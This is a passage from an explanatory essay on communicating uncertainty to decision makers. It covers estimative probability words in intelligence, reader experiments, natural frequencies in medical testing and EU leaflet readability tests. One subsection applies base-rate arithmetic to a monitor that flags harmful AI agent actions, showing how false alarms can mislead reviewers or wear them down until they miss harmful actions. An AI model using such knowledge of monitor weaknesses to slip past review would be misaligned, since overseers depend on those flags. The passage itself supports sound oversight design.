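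Since 2021, officials have added purple levels, phone alerts and expert groups in response to the disaster, and the Hurricane Center has changed its cone in response to research and feedback from users. AI did not prompt these changes. Even with a better rain forecast for Luxembourg in 2021, from an AI model or any other, the rule about Findel airport meant that the alert would have turned red only if the forecast for that one station had exceeded 80 mm in a day or 45 mm in six hours.

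## Intelligence estimates: probabilities in words and in numbers

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies told senior policymakers in a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the wording, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

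Kent then asked the rest of the board the same question. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. This was the 29th estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on phrases without agreeing on what they meant.

The planning staff had to decide what to do about the estimate, could not interpret it, and had no independent check except a chance conversation. This meets the test of oversight failure, but it differs from the warehouse flood forecast, where somebody knew that "unlikely" stood for 30%. The 1951 estimate had no agreed number for what its words meant. No attack came, and nobody can say whether that counts for or against the estimate. Even a long run of such estimates could not show whether the board was calibrated, because nobody would know which to count as 20% forecasts and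 which as 80% forecasts.

### Giving each word a range

Kent and a colleague on the board, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to set fixed meanings for the phrases. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, then realised the evidence was too poor for such fine distinctions. Next they started from the numbers and settled on five steps, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). They reserved "possible" for events whose chances nobody could estimate, and told writers never to strengthen it with an adjective, which ruled out "serious possibility".

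Some of Kent's colleagues liked the table and some laughed at it. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision. Kent gave up on printing it in every estimate. Photo interpreters had their own scale, on which "probable" meant roughly what Kent called "almost certain".

An official table came decades later. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes led Congress to require checks on whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put this requirement into practice. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the 2015 version, *Analytic Standards*. Its table has seven steps, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "roughly even chance" (45–55%) to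 "almost certain" (95–99%).

The directive also separates likelihood, the chance of the event, from confidence, which depends on the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. For example, someone can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. ODNI treats whether customers receive the message the analyst meant to send as part of accuracy. Keeping accuracy and interpretability apart makes it easier to see which has failed, but ODNI has a practical reason to link them, because clear wording lets others check whether a judgement was right.

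The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a probability scale whose terms overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66%, so it includes "very likely" (above 90%) and "virtually certain" (above 99%). *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that the overlap is not intuitive and that readers may wonder whether "likely" stops at 90%. The table below compares four scales.

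| Term | Kent | US Directive 203 | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 2–12% | 5–20% | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 10–40% | Below 33% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 60–90% | Above 66% |
| Very likely | 87–99% | 80–95% | Above 90% | Above 90% |

(NATO uses "highly" instead of "very". Kent's nearest terms for the top and bottom rows were "almost certainly not" and "almost certain".)

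A 30% chance is "unlikely" on all four scales, so the staff member who told the warehouse manager that flooding was unlikely was following best practice. Knowing the scale would have helped the manager if it was the US one, because its "unlikely" starts at 20% and the barriers are worth putting up at anything above 10%. On the IPCC's scale, the word could mean 2% or 32%, so the manager still wouldn't know whether to put them up.

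The US scale has the same problem one term lower. "Very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, and the manager's threshold falls within that range, so even a manager who knows exactly what the term means cannot tell what to do.

### Do readers know what the words mean?

Researchers test these scales by asking readers what probability they think the writer meant and comparing their answers with the official range.

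Wintle and colleagues did this with 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from published US intelligence reports, for example that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence they gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability the authors meant. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four formats:

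- the words alone
- the words with a link to the Directive 203 table
- the words with a range that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over them
- the words with the range in brackets, as in "likely (55–80%)"

The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the total span of the two. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scored 53%, because the two ranges overlap by 10 points and together span 19. The average score was 32% for words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the mouse and 66% with brackets. Fewer than half of those with a link clicked on it, and those who did opened the table for only about two of the eight sentences.

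Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this score penalises precision. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is well inside the official 55–80% but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin rescored the answers by the share of each reader's range that lay within the official range. Agreement rose to 51% for words alone, about 60% for the link and the mouse, and 82% for brackets, which still scored highest.

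The same two researchers also ran their own experiment, with 1,202 participants in Canada and the United States. Participants saw NATO's scale and then read a fictional forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a numerical range, or a word with a range. The range alone worked as well as the range with a word, and both worked much better than the word alone.

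People who saw only a word did badly, even though they had seen the scale moments earlier. Their median answer was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Nearly a quarter answered exactly 50%, compared with about 3% of those who saw only a range. Some who answered 50% may have meant "I don't know". The forecast also concerned *half* the civilians, which may have suggested 50% to people who were given no other number. Leaving out everyone who answered about 50% brought the medians back into the official ranges, but words still produced worse agreement than numbers.

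Both experiments built on work by David Budescu and colleagues, who had tested sentences from IPCC reports. The three sets of results can be compared by the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range:

| Scale | Words alone | Words, with a table available | Words with ranges | Ranges alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (Budescu and colleagues) | 21% | 19% | 30% | Not tested |
| US (924 participants) | 59% | 64% | 82% | Not tested |
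| NATO (1,202 participants) | Not tested | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The IPCC figures are low even with the numbers printed in the sentence, likely because the scale overlaps and because people's politics and beliefs about climate change influenced how they read the sentences. In another of Budescu's studies, readers opened the table only one time in eight. Still, the advantage of printing numbers beside the words has held up well, including in a study covering 24 countries and 17 languages.

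These experiments make bracketed ranges look slightly better than they are, because a reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" can answer the researchers' question by copying the range. The brackets still help, since readers don't have to know the scale. But the range only defines the word "likely". An analyst who thinks the chance is 57% and one who thinks it is 79% would print the same range, and readers could easily mistake it for the analyst's uncertainty about this particular event. If analysts drop the word, they can use the range to express that uncertainty, for example by writing "55–60%".

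Ho and colleagues (2015) tried to improve the scale by matching it to how readers understand the words. They set the boundary between two neighbouring words at the point where people found both equally suitable. For climate reports, they divided the range from 0 to 100% among four phrases, with no overlaps. In the supplement to their study, they report that this worked better than the IPCC's scale, and that a similar approach improved communication among intelligence analysts. The change is sensible and easy to make, but it can only bring a scale closer to the typical reader's understanding, and much of the problem is that readers differ from one another.

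People's interpretations of a probability word also differ from one situation to the next. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites research in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe. An "unlikely" war may therefore sound more probable than an "unlikely" delay to a trade deal, even if the analyst meant 30% in both cases.

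### Words that carry advice

Kent also noted in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that an analyst who follows the table and calls it "improbable" will probably sound much more negative than intended. He thought analysts could avoid this in many ways by using a few more words.

Psychologists now call the property behind this problem directionality. "Unlikely" and "doubtful" draw attention to the event not happening, while "a small chance" and "some possibility" draw attention to it happening. Two expressions can differ in this way even when people assign them the same probability.

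A phrase's direction can change decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it was effective as when they read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

Directionality also affects whom people trust. Jenkins, Harris and Lark had found that forecasters who said "unlikely" lost more credibility when the event happened than forecasters who gave a number. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, suspected that this evidence in favor of numbers was incomplete, because the experiments had included only forecasts that turned out badly.

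In two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, a financial adviser forecast whether a share would rise substantially. The adviser either called a rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a chance of about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the larger experiment). Participants imagined following the forecast by buying the share if the probability was high and not buying it if the probability was low. They then learned what the price had done and rated the adviser.

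When advisers had given a low probability and the price rose, those who had used numbers kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely", as in the earlier experiments. When the price fell, those who had said "unlikely" got more credit. The format made no difference for high probabilities.

In Collins and Mandel's explanation, "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so people judge the adviser by whether the advice worked out. "A 20% chance" is more ambiguous because the number is low but the phrase still refers to the chance of a rise, which someone hoping for a big gain might take as encouragement. In the larger experiment, people who received words generally found the implied recommendation clearer than the probability, and people who received numbers found the reverse.

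The researchers also measured how close each stated probability came to the outcome. After controlling for the implied advice and how it turned out, they found no detectable link between this measure and credibility. Officials who decide which analysts to trust from a few remembered hits and misses may therefore be rewarding lucky advice. A record of probabilities and outcomes would be a better guide, but keeping one requires analysts to commit to probabilities.

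Implied advice is a problem for an overseer because it depends on a threshold nobody has stated. "Unlikely" suggests leaving the barriers in the storeroom. At 30%, that is good advice for the neighbour with the expensive barriers but bad advice for the manager. The person who chose the word has made part of the decision for both of them, perhaps without meaning to. In intelligence this is also improper, because analysts are supposed to stay neutral on policy.

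### The case for words

Intelligence agencies still rely on words, even though numbers do much better in these experiments, partly because words are easier to write. Ho and colleagues cite research in which people overwhelmingly preferred to express uncertainty with vague terms, which seemed more natural to them. But readers usually prefer numbers, according to several studies that Collins and Mandel cite. An agency that writes for its customers should give more weight to the readers' preference.

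A better argument for words is that an exact number can overstate what the analyst knows. "37%" is too precise for an estimate based on three unreliable sources, for example. But a range such as "between 20% and 50%" avoids this problem, and it also shows how imprecise the estimate is.

Experience in Canada suggests that analysts can get used to numbers. From 2004 to 2011, Barnes, who led an intelligence unit there, had analysts add figures such as "1/10" to the words they used for probability. Some resisted at first because they feared that readers would take the figures for scientific calculations. In Barnes's account, they got used to the practice and paid more attention to their judgements. Barnes was reporting on a programme he had promoted himself, with no comparison group, so his account is evidence that the practice is workable, but not that it improved decisions. According to a history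 published by the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had already put percentages into two of its main product lines in 1976.

Words may be better than numbers at making readers notice uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people rated a current statistic as more uncertain when the message described its uncertainty in words. Those who saw the uncertainty as numbers gave about the same ratings as people who saw no mention of it. But a reader can feel very unsure and still not know whether the chance is 10% or 40%.

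An official may also learn too little from a number alone. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, argues that decision makers need the gist, meaning the bottom line in context, because they often lack the specialist knowledge to interpret an analysis correctly. A minister who reads "a 15% chance of a coup" may not know whether that is alarming or normal for the country in question. This is a good argument for adding a sentence of explanation, such as how often coups have happened there, but not for removing the 15%.

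Some people also defend implied advice, since an official with two minutes may want to know what to do more than what the odds are. The nurses in Brisbane said much the same about their warning scores. Collins and Mandel propose separating the two, with numbers for the forecast and openly argued reasons for the advice, so that the reader can reject the advice and still use the forecast.

The official words don't resolve another common worry, that many readers are bad with numbers. In both the 924-person and the 1,202-person experiments, people with weaker number skills also agreed less with the official scale about what the words mean. Each official word stands for a numerical range, which the reader has to remember as well as understand.

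Vagueness can also benefit the sender at the reader's expense. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) paid some senders to persuade readers rather than inform them, and found that these senders used imprecise language strategically. An expert who knows that the chance is 57% and wants it to sound higher can write "probable" without lying. In one of the two experiments, the senders were academic researchers and the readers were government policymakers, but the messages were about effect sizes in economics papers, not the chance of future events.

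*Retelling Uncertainty*, a conference poster by Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021), used messages from official documents and found that numbers were also more likely than words to convey the message accurately and without bias when people retold it. This matters in intelligence, where an analyst's judgement may pass through an editor, a briefer and an aide before it reaches the decision-maker.

Some critics accept the need for a scale but find the current one too complicated. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 framework, and proposes four steps instead of seven. If that experience is typical, readers who look up the official ranges may be applying them to words the writer used loosely.

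The proposed replacement also has problems. One of its four steps uses "possible" to mean 30% to 50%. Kent did not want numbers attached to that word, and in an early survey published by the CIA, 240 analysts and 63 policy officers disagreed about its meaning but largely agreed on "likely" and "probable". Wider steps would also be more likely to straddle the threshold at which a customer should act.

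### From online volunteers to officials

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who answered questions online about a sentence or two, with nothing at stake. Officials know more about the subject, read the rest of the report and can call the analyst to ask what a word means. They may also have firmer views, which could make their readings worse.

Training has a limited effect on how consistently people interpret probability words. Wintle and colleagues cite a study of weather forecasters who had learned to link particular phrases to particular numbers. When the context changed, their interpretations of the phrases varied as much as anyone else's. Ho and colleagues found that intelligence analysts' own understanding of probability words did not match the official scales.

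*Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) reports the most recent test with intelligence staff, in which 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets put numbers on terms from the British and American scales. Their median answers were 70% for "likely" and 30% for "unlikely", close to the intended values. But the median for "remote chance" was also 30%, although the term is meant to convey about 2.5% on the British scale, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 65%. For "highly unlikely" the median was 10%, which reverses the two lowest steps of the British scale. "Realistic possibility", which is meant to convey about 45% on the British scale, had a median of 60%.

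This may be partly because English was not the participants' first language. The wording of "remote chance" may also contribute, since it draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen, while "highly unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that it won't. The result is no less relevant to NATO, whose members share reports in English with colleagues who are not native speakers.

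Dhami and colleagues also tried showing probability by the darkness or thickness of lines on a chart. Neither worked better than words. When people saw the same item twice, they gave the same answer both times in 84% of cases for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. The study did not test numbers, because it aimed to find an alternative that agencies reluctant to use numbers might accept.

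The researchers had no access to policymakers, a limitation of most of this work, so the size of the effects is hard to generalise to them. With words alone, the share of readers whose best estimate fell in the official range was 21% in one experiment and 59% in another, and a cabinet secretary could do better or worse than either group. The direction of the effect is safer to generalise, because printing the numbers improved agreement on all three scales.

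Agreement is also only a first step towards usability. These experiments show whether readers can say what a forecast asserts, but few test whether readers make better decisions as a result. Still, an agency can easily measure agreement, and the same method can be used on language models that answer with "probably". Analysts would write down their probability before a report goes out, and the agency would later ask readers what probability they took from it. In 1951, writing down the probabilities would have shown that the board's own members disagreed, before any policymaker read the estimate.

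## Medical test results: percentages and natural frequencies

Numbers avoid much of the confusion that words such as "likely" cause, but people misread even exact, correct numbers. Psychologists have studied this mostly by asking people how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it.

Suppose 10,000 women attend breast cancer screening and 100 of them have cancer. Of these 100 women, 90 test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 891 also test positive. In total, 981 women test positive and 90 of them have cancer, so a woman who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having cancer.

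Doctors and textbooks often give the same facts as percentages. The chance of cancer is 1%. A woman with cancer has a 90% chance of testing positive, and a woman without it has a 9% chance. Many readers conclude that a woman who tests positive probably has cancer. In a study David Eddy reported in 1982, which used slightly different numbers, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance at 70% to 80%. The correct answer for those numbers was 7.8%, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) point out in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*.

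A doctor who has to act on a test result is its overseer, and one who mistakes a 9% chance of cancer for a 90% chance cannot interpret it. Patients normally have further tests before any treatment, which serve as an independent check, but these come too late for a woman whose doctor has already told her that she almost certainly has cancer.

### One rule, two formats

The correct answer follows from Bayes' rule, an 18th-century formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write C for cancer, + for a positive result and a vertical bar for "given":

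P(C | +) = P(C) × P(+ | C) ÷ [P(C) × P(+ | C) + P(not C) × P(+ | not C)]

With the screening figures, this is:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9%

With counts, the same rule needs one addition and one division:

90 ÷ (90 + 891) ≈ 9%

The 90% and the 9% in the first version are conditional probabilities. The 90% applies only to women with cancer, and the 9% only to women without it. Neither figure reflects how rare cancer is, so the reader has to account for the base rate by multiplying. The counts already include the base rate. There are only 90 true positives because only 100 of the women had cancer.

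Counts have this advantage only when they come from dividing up a single group of people, as natural frequencies do. The statement "900 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and so do 90 of every 1,000 women without it" uses whole numbers, but each count is out of a separate 1,000, so the statement leaves out the base rate, just as percentages do.

### The 1995 experiments

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this kind, including the mammography problem. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart, once with percentages and once with natural frequencies. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to within rounding and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students got 16% of answers correct with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies.

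Some versions left out the base rate and gave only the two figures needed for the answer. In the screening example, these would be the share of all women who both have cancer and test positive (0.9%) and the share of all women who test positive (9.81%). These versions raised the share of correct answers to 28% with percentages and 50% with counts.

The written working also shows how people went wrong. The table shows each method applied to the screening example, and the share of answers that used it when students had all the figures.

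| Method | Answer it gives | With percentages | With counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 9% | 16% | 46% |
| Take the 90% detection rate, or a figure close to it | About 90% | 23% | 12% |
| Multiply the base rate by the detection rate | 0.9% | 9% | 4% |
| Subtract the false positive rate from the detection rate | 81% | 7% | 1% |
| Repeat the base rate | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Other or unclear | Varies | 44% | 33% |

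Psychologists often call the problem "base-rate neglect". The term fits the people who answered 90% or 81%, but not those who multiplied 1% by 90%. This second group used the base rate but forgot the healthy women who test positive, so their answer was ten times too low. Percentages can therefore make an overseer too relaxed as well as too alarmed.

In another experiment, 15 students in Konstanz each worked through 72 tasks. Half gave the chances for one person, and half gave percentages of a group, such as "80% of women with cancer". Students did equally badly with both, which suggests that describing a group instead of one person does not help if the numbers are still percentages. Practice without feedback made almost no difference over the first 36 tasks.

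The Salzburg students had pens, paper and as much time as they wanted, and took about five minutes per problem in their first session. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an overseer would perform with only a few seconds.

### Do physicians do better?

*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) describes a test of physicians published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978. It asked them how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and 5% of healthy people test positive. The answer is about 2%, assuming that the test detects every case, because about 50 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does. Only 18% of the physicians got this right, and 45% answered 95%.

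Physicians also do better with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46% of physicians reached the correct answer with natural frequencies, and that the format helped in all four diagnostic tasks. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% could work out from percentages what a positive mammogram meant. After they learned to turn percentages into counts, 87% could. Because this improvement came from training, it doesn't show what would happen if only the numbers on a laboratory report changed.

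Training can also work without counts. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one study, medical students took a one-hour class on either drawing up counts or using Bayes' rule. Two months later, 47% of those taught counts solved a problem correctly, compared with 16% of those taught Bayes' rule. But in a South Korean study, about 86% of medical students succeeded right after either kind of training, and those who already knew the formula often did at least as well with it as with counts. The format may matter less for an overseer with a good grounding in statistics.

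### The 2017 meta-analysis

McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of 35 papers that had compared the two formats, with 9,611 participants in total. They estimated that 4% of people solve a plain problem with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. They also estimated how these rates change in other conditions:

| Condition | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain problem | 4% | 24% |
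| Problem with a diagram or picture | 26% | 47% |
| No payment | 10% | 41% |
| Payment for correct answers | 21% | 64% |
| Weaker number skills | 4% | 26% |
| Stronger number skills | 15% | 51% |

(The rows on payment and number skills come from smaller sets of studies, so each pair is comparable only within itself.)

Adding a diagram to percentages helped about as much as replacing the percentages with counts, and doing both helped most. Students, physicians and managers did slightly better than the general public in both formats, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on.

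The 24% success rate with natural frequencies, often quoted as an average, is an estimate for a study with no diagram, no simplified version of the problem and no expert participants. In the individual comparisons, success with natural frequencies ranged from 2% to 90%, with a median of about 40%. The conditions that McDowell and Jacobs examined left most of this variation unexplained. The advantage over percentages is therefore much better established than any particular success rate.

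### Why many people still fail

Weber, Binder and Krauss started from the 24% in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (2018). They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers, one problem with percentages and one with natural frequencies, and asked them to write down their calculations. In 49% of the problems with natural frequencies, students calculated with probabilities anyway. They turned percentages into counts only 18% of the time.

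Among students who received counts, those who used them were right 61% of the time, compared with 9% for those who switched to probabilities. The students chose their own method, but a preference for counts among better mathematicians probably doesn't explain the gap. Students on the most demanding mathematics course were right more than twice as often as the rest, yet were no more likely to use counts.

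Weber and colleagues think German schools are partly responsible, because they teach probability mainly through percentages and fractions. Students may stick to the method they know, or suspect that counting people is not proper mathematics. If so, the problem could be worse among technically trained overseers, who have had more practice with probabilities.

Even readers who keep the counts may not know which ones to use. In *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024) report seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general public. When medical screening problems were worded as in earlier studies, only 1% to 4% of people solved the natural-frequency versions, little better than with percentages.

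The researchers then reworded the problems without changing the numbers. In a problem about a Down's syndrome test, they replaced "12 of every 15 such women" with a full description of who the 12 and the 15 were. They introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", which hinted that readers should add the two numbers. They also worded the question in the same order as the answer blanks, asking for the number of women with an affected child out of the number with a positive result. The success rate rose to between 10% and 28%. In one of the experiments, 87% of participants solved a plain arithmetic problem but only 21% solved the reworded screening problem, so most of those who failed the screening problem could probably have done the arithmetic.

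Sirota and colleagues accepted only exact answers, but an overseer usually needs only an answer on the right side of the threshold for action. In their first experiment, the typical answer was 53 percentage points off with percentages and only about one point off with counts. This difference is weaker evidence for counts than it looks, because most of the near misses came from people repeating the base rate of 1%, which happened to be close to the correct 1.9%. In the breast cancer example, the same mistake gives 1% instead of 9%, so a doctor who orders more tests at anything above 5% would make the wrong decision.

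### Who benefits most?

*Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, found that natural frequencies mostly helped those with high numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and basic probability. This is awkward if the format is meant to help people who struggle with numbers. According to *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (Brase and Hill, 2015), earlier work on other kinds of decisions had suggested the opposite, that people with low numeracy gained most from a helpful format. This may be because more numerate people can convert the numbers for themselves.

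McDowell and Jacobs's estimates can support either view of who benefits more from natural frequencies. Success rose by 22 percentage points among people with weaker number skills and by 36 points among those with stronger skills. The relative gain was larger in the weaker group, which became about six times as likely to succeed, compared with a little over three times for the stronger group. The estimates for the weaker group are very imprecise. Natural frequencies probably help both groups, but they can't be expected to make up for poor number skills.

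### An evolved feel for counts, or visible groups?

Researchers have argued for three decades about why natural frequencies help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue from evolution that the mind works best with counts, because people met events one at a time and could remember how often things happened long before anyone invented percentages. They imagine an old physician in a society without writing who has seen eight people with a certain symptom who had the disease and 95 with the symptom who did not. When a new patient has the symptom, the physician can judge the risk from those two counts.

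The rival explanation, known as nested sets, is that counts help because they make it easy to see which group is part of which. For example, the 90 women with cancer are among the 981 who test positive. If so, any other format that shows this clearly should work as well, even without counts.

Natural frequencies are counts and also show the groups, so an ordinary comparison with percentages cannot show which of these features helps people. Both sides also accept that natural frequencies make the arithmetic easier. A test that separates the two explanations has to keep the numbers and the groups the same and change only whether people think of the numbers as counts of events.

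One way to do this is to describe a single person's "chances": out of 10,000 chances, a woman has 100 of having cancer, and 90 of those come with a positive result. Brase found that this worked less well than counting 10,000 women, although the two should work equally well if visible groups are all that matters. Among people who read the same "chances" text, those who thought of the numbers as counts also did better than those who thought of them as probabilities. Brase and Hill regard this as strong evidence for the evolutionary account, since everyone had the same text and the same sum to do. But the participants chose how to read the text, and those who pictured counts may have been better at such problems anyway. McDowell and Jacobs also found an advantage for counts over "chances" (40% against 19%), but their estimate comes from only three papers and has a wide margin of error.

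Pictures can also test whether the mind prefers things it can count. If it does, rows of little figures should help more than overlapping circles, which show the groups but contain nothing to count. Brase found this too, with circles containing dots falling in between. However, Fenwick and colleagues describe experiments in which lifelike figures helped no more than abstract ones, and pictures helped only when they clarified groups that the text had left unclear.

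The two accounts also differ on how much thinking the problems take. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer reasoned that an evolved ability should work more or less automatically, whereas sorting out groups takes deliberate analysis. People who tend to stop and reflect do solve more of these problems, even when the numbers are given as counts. Brase replies that such people may simply be better at turning a written problem into counts in their heads.

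Visible groups and easier arithmetic explain most of these results, though counts may also help in themselves. Fenwick and colleagues' main complaint about the debate is that neither account does much to explain how trained people learn to succeed with percentages. Someone designing a test report can largely ignore the dispute, because both sides would recommend counts from a single group and would disagree only about what kind of picture to put beside them.

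### The same arithmetic for AI alerts

Companies that run AI agents may use a detector to flag harmful actions for a person to review. Suppose the agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The detector catches 95 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
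| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 flags, 95 mark harmful actions, which is about 1 in 106. Yet the developer could truthfully say that the detector catches 95% of harmful actions, clears 99% of harmless ones and is right 99% of the time. An overseer who knows only these figures could easily believe that nearly every flag marks a harmful action.

The overall accuracy is high because almost all actions are harmless. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time, just as the forecaster who always wrote "no rain" was usually right. The 95% and the 99% are more informative, but they are conditional probabilities, like the 90% and the 9% in the screening example, and do not show that harmful actions are rare.

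Test results can also hide the problem. If a developer tests the same detector on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions, it will flag 950 harmful ones and 10 harmless ones, so 99% of its flags will be real. The detector is no worse in use, but only 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, compared with half in the test. Even if it caught every harmful action, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be real. For half of the flags to be real, the share of harmless actions it flags would have to fall about a hundredfold.

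The detector is still useful. A flag raises the chance that an action is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106, or 0.94%, and the right response depends on the costs. Suppose that a harmful action causes a loss of 5,000, reviewing a flag costs 10, and blocking an action without review costs 500 in lost work. By the cost-loss rule, review is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.2%, and automatic blocking when it is above 10%. The overseer should therefore review every flag and block nothing without review. An overseer who believed that a flagged action was 95% likely to be harmful would block all 10,094 flagged actions, nearly all of them harmless. After a hundred false alarms in a row, an overseer may also stop reviewing flags and miss the 95 harmful actions.

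An overseer who makes either mistake cannot interpret the flags, and if nothing else would catch a harmful action, oversight has failed. The review screen could fix this by showing the counts: "Of the last 10,094 flags, 95 were harmful actions and 9,999 were harmless." It can also give the result directly, as "about 1 flag in 100 is real". Most of the experiments above tested whether people could calculate the answer, which a reviewer does not need to do. The counts are still worth showing, because "1 in 100" looks like a mistake to anyone who has heard that the detector is 99% accurate.

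These experiments used medical and everyday problems, not AI alerts, so the benefit for reviewers is an extrapolation. The closest match is Weber and colleagues' problem about heroin addiction, which has the same base rate of 1 in 10,000. Students solved it 51% of the time with counts and 22% with percentages. Counts made almost no difference (22% against 19%) in their other problem, which was about drunk drivers and had a base rate of 1 in 100. The students had a calculator and about 12 minutes per problem. A reviewer who spent only one minute on each of 10,094 flags would need 168 hours.

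The counts have to come from the system's actual use. Reviewers can get them by recording which flags turned out to be real, without knowing how many harmful actions the detector missed. The record is only as accurate as their reviews, and someone has to keep it up to date because the agents can change. If a new model took ten times as many harmful actions, 950 of 10,940 flags would be real, or about 1 in 12, and a screen that still showed 1 in 106 would make the overseer far too relaxed about each flag.

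## Medicine leaflets: a legal test of whether readers understand

Nearly every medicine sold in the European Union comes with a package leaflet, a folded sheet that covers doses, warnings and side effects. To get a medicine approved, the company normally has to test a new leaflet and show that ordinary people can find and understand the information in it.

### The legal duty

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/27/EEC* (1992) already aimed for people to use medicines correctly, based on "full and comprehensible information". The current rules, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), require a leaflet to be both correct and clear. To be correct, it has to agree with the summary of product characteristics, the regulator-approved description of the medicine for health professionals. Under Article 63(2), it also has to be clear and understandable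 enough for users to act appropriately, with a health professional's help if necessary.

Article 59(3) also requires the leaflet to reflect the results of consultations with the patients it is meant for, to ensure that it is "legible, clear and easy to use".

The pass mark comes from the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009), not from either article. For each piece of information, 90% of test participants should be able to find it, and 90% of those should show that they understand it. Since 90% of 90% is 81%, regulators accept correct answers from 16 of 20 participants.

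Neither a patient who misreads a leaflet nor a resident who misreads the hurricane cone is responsible for overseeing anything. The regulator is responsible for approving the leaflet, but its experts cannot easily judge how someone who knows no medicine will understand it. Results from tests on readers give them something to check. A care worker who hands out tablets also has a duty, so oversight has failed if they cannot interpret the leaflet and no nurse or pharmacist checks the dose.

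### How a test works

The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging* sets out the procedure:

1. The company picks out the information that matters most for safe use and writes 12 to 15 open questions about it. Some describe a situation, such as a missed dose, and ask what the participant would do.
2. It recruits people who might plausibly need the medicine but have never taken it. It leaves out health professionals, highly educated people and those who work with documents every day.
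3. It tries out the questions in a pilot.
4. Each participant reads a mock-up of the leaflet, and an interviewer then asks the questions aloud.
5. The participant has to find each answer in the leaflet and give it in their own words. The interviewer may repeat a question but not help. An answer that takes more than two minutes to find often counts as not found.
6. After about ten interviews, the company improves the leaflet and tests it on new participants.

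Recording whether people find the answer separately from whether they understand it shows the company what to fix. The layout or headings are probably at fault if people cannot find the answer, and the wording probably is if they find it but misunderstand it.

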